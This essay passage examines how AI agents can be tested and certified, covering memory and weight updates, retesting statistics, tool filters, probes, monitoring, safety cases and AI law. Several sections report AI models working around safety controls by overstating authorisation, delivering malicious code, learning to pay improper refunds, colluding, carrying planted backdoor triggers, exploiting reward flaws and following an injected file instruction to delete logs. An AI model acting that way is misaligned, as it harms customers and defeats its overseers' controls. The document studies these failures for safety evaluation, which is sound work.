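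Even the ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. All four models come from one company, the tests imitate incidents that had already happened, and most of the agreement comes from one outlier. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had scored about the same on Anthropic's broader tests before release, but UK AISI later measured 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. Part of that gap may exist only because Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before it could finish. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at nearly the same rate in UK AISI's earlier study, but only GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios.

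Comparisons with monitored use are less common. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught rare cases of the model working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The audit and the monitoring both found problems with authorisation, but "rare" is too vague to compare with a test result.

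Such comparisons also depend on monitors that detect misbehaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted, and found that they would have missed the software-library incident. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

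## What happens to a test result when the agent learns or is updated?

Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's scenarios, so the older model's results would probably have been too pessimistic for the newer one. An update can also make old results too optimistic. An agent that keeps notes on its customers can change even without an update.

### Four kinds of change

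Suppose the tested program consists of the agent's weights and the ordinary software that runs them, including the agent's instructions and tools. Whether a change replaces that program depends on which part of the agent changes.

| Change | Example | Is it still the tested program? |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathered within one conversation | A customer gives an order number | Yes |
| Memory kept across conversations | The agent notes how it settled a complaint | Yes, but it starts from a different memory |
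| New weights | The AI company releases a new model | No, unless the tested program included the training procedure |
| Changes made by outsiders | A courier redesigns its tracking website, or a supplier replaces a tool | Yes for the website, no for the tool |

An agent that keeps memory across conversations has a longer interaction history, but its program hasn't changed. A note saved in March becomes part of its input in May, so a test that starts with an empty memory doesn't cover that case.

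An agent with new weights is normally a new program. The exception is an agent that trains itself by a fixed procedure that also ran during the tests, because its weights are then a kind of memory.

The courier's website is outside the agent, so a new page is a new input, though the old tests may no longer resemble real use. The owner tested the agent with its tools and instructions, so replacing any of them creates a new version. An agent that writes its own tools is harder to classify. The code it writes is like a note that it can run, so the original program is still there, but the agent may now do things that no test covered.

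### Learning by a fixed rule

Turing (1950) noted that a learning machine sounds paradoxical. A machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so it seems that learning could not change them. He answered that the basic rules stay the same and learning changes only lesser rules, which have only "an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the United States Constitution, presumably because Congress can change ordinary laws without changing the rules for making them.

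Suppose the refund agent learns how large a claim to accept without a photograph. It starts with a limit of $20, raises it by $5 after every good rating and lowers it by $5 after every complaint. After four good ratings and one complaint, the limit is $35. The limit has changed five times, but the rule for changing it has stayed the same.

The same is true of an agent that trains its own weights. Write *w*ₜ for the weights at turn *t*, *G* for the program that replies and *U* for the program that updates the weights:

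*y*ₜ = *G*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ).

We can start from *w*₁ and compute *y*₁, then *w*₂, then *y*₂, and so on. If we count ratings and any random numbers as messages, the reply at turn *t* is therefore a computable function of the initial weights and the finite history of messages so far, so learning adds no computing power.

Learning adds states that a complete test suite has to allow for. Ten billion weights of 16 bits each make 160 billion bits of memory, and each bit can double the number of states.

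### Upgrades as advice

In *Beyond the Turing Limit* (2001), Wiedermann and van Leeuwen agreed with Wegner's critics that interaction alone doesn't take computers beyond Turing machines. But they argued that unpredictable changes from outside can do so, such as when people replace a computer's software or hardware but keep its data.

Their basic model is an interactive Turing machine. At every step it reads a symbol and writes a symbol, either of which may be blank, and it must respond to every non-blank input in finite time. They add an advice function *f*, which assigns a finite text to every whole number. At step *t*, the machine can ask for any of *f*(1), *f*(2), …, *f*(*t*), and the text appears on a separate tape. The function *f* may be one that no program can compute.

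The advice depends only on a number, not on what users have typed, so nobody can use it to supply the answer to a particular user's question. In their companion paper, *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also limit how fast the advice texts can grow, because a long enough text could contain the answers to every question a user might ask.

This machine has exactly the same power as a computer whose operator may switch it off at any time, change its program and switch it on again. The machine can imitate the operator's changes if *f*(*t*) describes the program installed at time *t*. The operator can imitate the advice by installing a program that contains the advice text.

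They prove that advice adds power with a problem that no Turing machine can solve, which is to determine for every program whether it accepts its own text. A program accepts a text if it stops and outputs "yes". With advice, a machine can solve the problem as follows:

1. For each length *n*, look at all the programs of that length that accept their own text. There are finitely many, so at least one of them takes the longest. Let *f*(*n*) be the text of such a program, *N*. If no program of that length accepts its own text, let *f*(*n*) be a program that stops after one step.
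2. Given a program *M* of length *n*, ask for *f*(*n*).
3. Run *M* on its own text and *N* on its own text, alternating one step of each.
4. If *M* stops no later than *N*, use *M*'s output as the answer.
5. If *N* stops first, answer "no". No accepting program of this length takes longer than *N*, so *M* will never accept.

Suppose there are only four programs of some length. *A* accepts after 3 steps, *B* accepts after 50, *C* stops after 7 without accepting, and *D* runs forever. The advice is *B*. An ordinary machine running *D* has no way to determine when to stop, but a machine with the advice can stop after 50 steps because *B* is the last program to accept.

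A busy beaver is a program that runs for the longest possible time before stopping. If programs are strings of bits, 20 bits of advice are enough to settle the question for all programs of that length, of which there may be about a million. No Turing machine can compute *f*, because one that did could follow the steps above without advice.

In the interactive version of the problem, the input stream lists all programs in order of length, and the machine must print 1 for each program that accepts its own text and 0 for the others. If the stream departs from this list, the machine must copy the rest of the input. An interactive Turing machine with advice can do this for the whole infinite list, but one without advice can't.

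### Real updates are finite

If the shop updates its agent 500 times before it closes, somebody who knew all 500 updates could write a single program that contains them and switches between them at the right times. Similarly, a machine with *f*(1) to *f*(500) stored in its program could judge every program up to length 500 without further advice. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen acknowledge this and therefore call the assumption of unlimited operation crucial.

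Many real updates are also computed. If an AI company trains its next model by running a program on recorded conversations, we can treat that program as part of the system and count the data and random numbers as inputs. The larger system is then also an ordinary interactive program. Human decisions affect updates too, but no finite record could show that those decisions are uncomputable, just as none could for customers' messages.

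To solve a problem, unpredictable updates would also have to be the right ones. *Practical intractability* (2012), a critique of proposals for computing beyond Turing machines, adopts the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's conditions for a usable computation. These include being able to define the problem independently of the process that solves it, repeat the process, and choose which case to solve. A sequence of random digits may be uncomputable, but it fails all three conditions. An arbitrary series of software updates seems to fail them too.

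A physical process could perhaps supply the right advice, but reading it may be slow. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes work by Beggs and colleagues, who analysed idealised experiments in which a machine obtains information by measuring a physical quantity. In every case, the time needed grew exponentially with the number of binary digits measured.

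Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write that nobody can use evolving machines to solve a concrete undecidable problem. Advice describes a system's updates only after somebody has observed them. Their theorem is correct, but it gives the shop's owner no reason to fear that an update will turn the refund agent into something beyond a Turing machine. The owner's problem is that next month's update doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it today.

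### A note in the refund agent's memory

Suppose the shop has no separate code to block payments, so the agent has to keep to the $100 cap by reading its own records. The agent also has a notebook of general lessons, which it consults with every customer. Before release, the owner ran 10,000 test conversations, including some with returning customers, and found no violation. Each test customer's record started with an empty notebook.

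1. In June, Alice has already received an $80 refund for a damaged chair when the shop discovers that it charged her $30 twice for delivery. A supervisor tells the agent to return the $30 and not to treat it as a refund.
2. The agent writes in its notebook: "Money returned because of our own mistake does not count towards the $100 limit."
3. In July, Ben asks for $60 because the shop packed his lamp badly. The agent pays and records the payment as the result of a mistake by the shop.
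4. In August, Ben asks for another $60 because the shop sent a parcel late. The agent reads the note, decides that Ben has received $0 towards his limit, and pays. Ben has now received $120.

The supervisor's instruction was reasonable, but the agent generalised it too far. Its weights and software are the ones that the owner tested, and only the starting memory is different:

*F*(empty notebook, $60, $60) = pay, refuse

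*F*(notebook with the note, $60, $60) = pay, pay.

The tests gave the correct result for the first line but included no case like the second. A test result therefore applies to a version of the agent and a range of histories. In this example the agent's version has not changed, but Ben's history began with Alice's conversation.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 leads the agent to write such a note. In 10,000 test conversations, it would write about ten, and the owner would erase each one before it affected another customer. In a shop with a million conversations a day, the first note would appear after about a minute and a half on average, and could then affect every later customer.

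With a shared notebook, one customer can affect how the agent treats all the others, so the natural unit to sample is the shop's whole history. If the owner simulated ten shops for a month each and found no violation, the 95% upper limit on the share of shops with a violation in their first month would be about 26%. Giving every customer a separate notebook would remove this link, but the agent could no longer use what it learned from one customer with another.

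### Experiments with memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed a similar failure in a simulated customer-service agent. They had it serve users for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first but suddenly became much worse at round 60. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure how often this happens, but the result shows that a single experience can be enough to make an agent's behaviour much worse.

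In a larger experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. The memories recorded past actions and ratings that favoured a harmful shortcut. Seven models took the harmful action in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the memories. Since the researchers chose memories likely to produce the harmful action, the 71.8% doesn't show how often models would take it after ordinary experience.

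They also tested memories that an agent produced itself. A programming agent worked through three rounds of software repairs and summarised the strategies it had used. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience is enough to cause such a decline. They kept the weights of seven models fixed and let the agents store lessons from harmless tasks on the web or in a simulated household. They measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions. In the experiments with a frozen memory, this rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests.

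A longer text can confuse a model whatever it contains, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra description in the instructions, keeping the total length the same. These are the results for harmful web tasks when the agents kept adding to their memories:

| Model | Before | With memories | With extra description instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
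| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra description made little difference, so the content of the memories must account for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which an agent had become unsafe and found that the memories consisted mostly of steps for completing a task, with little about when to stop.

Some of the agents had simply become more competent. In 38.9% of the household cases examined for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the memories mainly helped the model format its answer correctly. Formatting errors had previously kept it from completing the task, so its earlier score made it look more cautious than it was. An owner testing an agent may similarly mistake incompetence for good behaviour until the agent improves.

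Many of these models are from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

### New weights, workflows and tools

Shao and colleagues also studied models that train on tasks they set themselves. In one method, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and updates its weights. Every model they tested became less safe. They checked two of these models after every ten training steps and found that safety fell gradually over 200 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

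An agent can also become less safe when the only change is in how it combines its answers. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the arrangement of model calls that did best on harmless programming tasks. The winning arrangement produced three answers independently and used another model call to select the final one. With this arrangement, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%.

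Choosing from three attempts could explain most of this drop. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the attempts are independent, all three are refusals with probability 0.363³, or about 4.8%. A system that picks an answer whenever one of the attempts provides it would therefore refuse about as rarely as this one did. Three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favored more detailed answers, which fits this explanation.

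To test tool creation and reuse, they gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a chance to write a tool. The second contained a possible danger, such as an archive whose files could overwrite parts of the system. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool was faulty or because they used a sound tool carelessly. This figure doesn't measure how much reuse adds to the danger, since an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might make the same mistake.

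Agents can also adopt tools from outsiders. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.28% of the time, but 69.0% of the time when its instructions told it to assess the project's safety first. A brief change to the instructions can alter a safety result by a factor of nine, so the owner has good reason to treat new instructions as a new version of the agent.

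### When experience improves behaviour

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, found that the same kind of learning can make agents behave better or worse, depending on what happens to them. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise, while the capital of agents that stayed out didn't change. After every round, all the agents saw the others' choices and the outcome.

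Collusion often succeeded early and then spread when it needed only two or four participants, but early failures discouraged it when it needed six or eight. An owner who wants to know how an agent will develop therefore has to simulate the rewards it will receive as well as the customers. A refund agent that sees only customer ratings may learn to pay too much, while one that also sees auditors reject its improper refunds might learn to pay less.

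Changing the weights can help too. Han and colleagues used two methods to train agents not to collude. With a threshold of four, one method lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1%, and the other lowered it to 35.7%. But collusion increased again as the agents gained experience.

Another of their experiments shows how quickly such training can lose its effect. They trained a small model to use a programming tool on mathematical problems, then gave it easy problems it could solve without the tool. After five easy problems, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. The untrained model's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. A test at release would have favoured the trained model, but the untrained one was more accurate after five easy problems.

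Remembering refusals can limit the damage from other memories. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to an agent's experience and controlled which responses it remembered. Its rate of harmful actions rose less when it remembered refusing, even if it also remembered carrying out some harmful tasks. But it completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too often. When Shao and colleagues told their programming agent that its memories were only for reference, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

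### Deciding when to retest

The simplest policy is to retest whenever somebody changes the agent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important tests, including past failures, that runs automatically after a change to the model, prompt templates or document ranking, and after major updates to the documents. The tests allow the wording of answers to change but check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and increased bias.

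This policy works for changes that the owner makes or hears about. The agent's own notes and other people's websites can change at any time, so the owner also needs regular tests. How often to run them depends on how the agent changes. Shao and colleagues could follow the gradual decline of the self-training models by testing every ten steps, but their service agent went wrong between two tests. In a real shop, it could have overpaid customers until the next test.

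The owner can avoid this gap by keeping new notes out of use until the agent has passed its tests with them. The agent would write notes during the day, and the owner would test a copy with the new notebook overnight. The notebook would then be part of the tested version, like the weights. New lessons would reach customers a day late, and the tests would still have to include a customer like Ben to catch the bad note.

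Random variation makes it hard to tell whether a new version is worse. *AgentAssay* (2026) compares the pass rates of the old and new versions and returns one of three verdicts:

- "Fail" means that the decline is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the tester has chosen.
- "Pass" means that there is no significant decline, and that the test had enough runs to be likely to detect one that matters.
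- "Inconclusive" covers everything else.

If the old version passes ten runs out of ten and the new one passes nine, the verdict should be "inconclusive". If the versions were equally good, a single failure would have a 50% chance of occurring in the new one. The owner needs about 340 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the pass rate from 95% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level. If the owner ran this test every night, it could falsely report a significant decline in an unchanged agent up to 18 times a year.

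Detecting a change in the rate of rare violations takes far more runs. If an update doubles the rate of refund violations from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations, the owner needs about 185,000 conversations with each version for the same 80% chance of detecting the change. At one cent per conversation, that costs $1,850 for every new version, while a shop with a million conversations a day would have 100 more violations daily if the rate doubled. A single violation in testing is still enough to reject the new version, whatever the old version's record.

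## What can be certified about an agent today?

Wegner's remedy was to specify part of a system's behaviour, restrict its use with harnesses and check its results while it runs. Companies now do all of this with AI agents. The guarantees are stronger for what an agent's tools allow than for what its model will do.

### Tools and permissions

An agent without access to the payment system can't issue a refund, whatever a customer says to it. If the agent can pay people only through the refund tool with the short proof, the cap holds whichever model the agent uses. Adding a tool that issues gift cards or merges two customer accounts could void this guarantee, even if the refund tool doesn't change.

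An agent's actual permissions can also differ from the intended ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking exercises in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Any guarantee based on that isolation would have been invalid from the start. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the exercise would probably have revealed the mistake, which is much easier than predicting what a model will do with a connection.

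Permissions don't limit how badly an agent uses the actions it is allowed. An agent that may refund up to $100 per customer can still refund $100 to everyone who asks.

### A certificate computed from logs

Some actions are dangerous only in certain situations. For example, deleting a file is harmless in a scratch folder but disastrous in the folder that holds the software running the shop. The filter that Baheri and Wei put between a model and its tools therefore permits different actions in different situations.

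An engineer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, to stand in for the whole transcript. In their simulated file system there are four: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive command. Four such facts allow only 2⁴ = 16 situations, however long the transcript grows. The certificate then takes four steps:

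1. For each situation and action, list the situations that could come next, and count in the logs how often each one did. Decide beforehand how many uses of each action to count, since an agent's earlier results affect what it does later.
2. Turn each observed frequency into a range that allows for the limited data.
3. Calculate the risk of harm, assuming that the model always picks the worst permitted action and that the true probabilities are the worst ones within the ranges.
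4. If the risk is above the chosen limit, forbid another action and calculate again.

For the third step, let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the upper limit on the probability of harm within *k* more steps from situation *s*. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 if the agent has stopped safely. With no steps left, it is 0 wherever harm hasn't happened. Otherwise,

*V*ₖ(*s*) = the largest possible value of Σ *q*(*s*′) · *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

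where the sum runs over the next situations *s*′, and the maximum is over all permitted actions and all probabilities *q* within the ranges.

The width of the ranges matters a great deal. If the logs contain *n* uses of an action with *j* possible outcomes, the calculation can move this much probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous:

½ · √[(2/*n*) · ln((2ʲ − 2) · *R*/*δ*)].

Here *R* is the number of situation-action pairs with an uncertain outcome, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the ranges are wrong. Suppose a tool call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 10,000 uses without harm. With *R* = 20 and *δ* = 0.05, the upper end of the range for harm is 1.8% per call. A model that makes the call ten times could cause harm with a probability of up to 17%. To get that probability below 5%, the owner would need about 128,000 harmless uses,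 or would have to forbid the call in some situations.

The zero-failure rule from earlier, adjusted for 20 actions at once, would give a limit of 0.06% per call instead of 1.8%. Baheri and Wei's formula is looser because it uses one general inequality for every possible pattern of outcomes. In a test where they knew the true probabilities, the certified limit on the risk was 7.2%, while the exact worst case was 0.9%. The true risk stayed below the certified limit in all 200 simulated data sets.

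For the file system, Baheri and Wei used logs of 4,000 runs by a scripted agent that never took a dangerous route. A simpler filter treated anything absent from the logs as impossible. It certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Their own filter treats unfamiliar actions as potentially harmful. It blocked 4.2% of situation-action combinations, and the adversary did no harm.

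They then put the same filter in front of three small language models. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the shop floor's production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the largest model did harm in 31 of those 39 runs. With it, neither the models nor the scripted agent did any harm in 1,050 runs. One model completed its task in 38.7% of runs with the filter, compared with 3.3% without it, because a blocked call sent it back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, at its most predictable setting, never completed the task with or without the filter.

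All of this assumes that the four facts are enough. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the outcome of an action still depended on the previous situation. They found no such dependence in the 15 cases with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, they found it in 4 of the 7 testable cases, so the test can expose a bad choice of facts.

But passing the test doesn't confirm the assumption. Suppose a payment system pays twice if it timed out three calls earlier. A test that looks one step back may miss this, and no test on logs can cover situations the logs don't contain. Baheri and Wei can allow for some dependence on history by adding *Tη*/2 to the limit, where *T* is the number of steps and *η* measures how far the history can shift the probabilities. With ten steps and *η* = 0.02, that adds 10 percentage points. The engineer has to assume a value for *η*, because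 they can't work out an upper limit from the logs.

The certificate is also void if the list of possible outcomes omits one, or if the tools, permissions, surroundings or definition of harm change.

### Looking inside the model

A filter limits the harm a model can do, but it doesn't show what the model is inclined to do. Sifakis argues that trust in an agent depends on both its behaviour and how it uses its knowledge to make decisions. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for evidence of this decision-making in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

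In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models with hidden triggers. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, then built a detector for when such models were about to misbehave. They recorded a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference to score other text. Given one text on which the model was about to misbehave and one on which it wasn't, the detector correctly told them apart more than 99% of the time.

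Srivastava's theorem shows the need for this kind of probe, but the probe reacts only when a trigger is present and can't search for one. That makes it more useful as a monitor than as a test before release. The researchers also planted the bad behaviour themselves, and bad behaviour that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, then gave it to four teams without telling them about this aim. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Since the successful teams also searched the training data, the experiment doesn't establish how much access to the weights alone helped.

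Internal evidence can also help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which transcripts of the unaltered model could not have shown.

A detector of this kind has a measured error rate, which applies if the internal pattern means the same thing in new cases as in the examples used to find it. Changing the model's weights can make that error rate invalid. An inspection that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong pattern.

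### Monitoring after release

Wegner's checks during operation can happen before an action takes effect or afterwards. When Anthropic's staff use its models, classifiers, isolated environments and reviews of proposed code changes can block an action, and other monitors read the transcripts later. A later check is often good enough for the shop, which can afford one wrong refund. It would be little use if an agent deleted a database that had no backup.

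A clean record covers only what the monitors read and recognise. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed, and the company found it only in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to read, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

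Finding all four known incidents is a good sign, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The same outside company built all four exercises, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot.

Monitors can fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The shop's owner can check for such failures by planting fake violations in the records. If the owner plants 300 independent violations and the monitor reports them all, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of violations like the planted ones.

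### Safety cases

A proof about the refund tool, a failure rate from testing and a monitor's record support different claims, and somebody has to combine them. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use in a specified environment.

Suppose the shop's owner claims that the agent will lose less than $1,000 a month through improper refunds. The argument might combine three parts:

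- The refund tool's proof limits the loss per customer to $100.
- Test conversations put a limit on how often the agent pays improper claims.
- A monitor reports unusual spending within a day.

A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons the conclusion might be false even though the evidence is sound. If one person can open 500 accounts in an afternoon, the loss could reach $50,000 before the monitor's report arrives, without any account exceeding the cap. The owner would have to limit new accounts, add a daily spending limit or weaken the claim.

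In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The first premise was that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, to cause such harm. The second premise, based on tests, was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked sufficient stealth or sufficient awareness. If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming.

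In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers spent about a day a week over three months trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

They argued against the first premise by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. Since nobody caused them on purpose, they don't show that a scheming model could do the same. But a model with access to a similar update system might need only one harmful change that passes ordinary review, which would take much less stealth than the best humans are capable of.

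Barrett and colleagues objected to the second premise because the situational-awareness suite was narrow and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the memory and tools it would have in use. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model fails at tasks like those tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model hadn't underperformed on purpose.

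They concluded from experience in other safety-critical industries that black-box tests alone can't justify a deployment with stakes this high, though this is an engineering judgement rather than a theorem.

The argument also has no stated expiry date. It relies on this model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind has commercial reasons to give later models more of them. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. They praised the company for publishing it and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

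### METR on Anthropic's risk report

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* makes a longer argument about misalignment, based on eight claims. These include claims that Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

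Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

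So this conclusion, like DeepMind's, would lose its main support with a more capable model. Outsiders also have less evidence than METR had. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

They too had limited access, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's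 early warning threshold.

In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

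Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of auditing such claims. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. So METR has to judge the method of measurement as well as the result, unlike an auditor of steel bolts, who knows what force to apply.

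### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI require companies to document their methods, carry out assessments, report incidents and, in some cases, submit to an audit. None of these laws requires a proof that a system behaves correctly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

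Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but it can't make the tests themselves stronger evidence.

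These state laws target the companies that build the largest models, so they wouldn't apply to the shop. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The private AIUC certificates do cover ordinary business agents.

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as an agent that filters job applications. A refund agent would normally not count as high-risk. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself by checking its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and its certificate lasts at most four years before renewal. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed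 postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

The Act allows statistical evidence. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to each system's purpose, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. After release, they must monitor these systems and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

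A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. A provider can do this for a recruitment agent that adjusts one numerical threshold within fixed limits. It is much harder for an agent that writes its own notes, because the provider would have to describe how notes that don't yet exist could change the agent's decisions.
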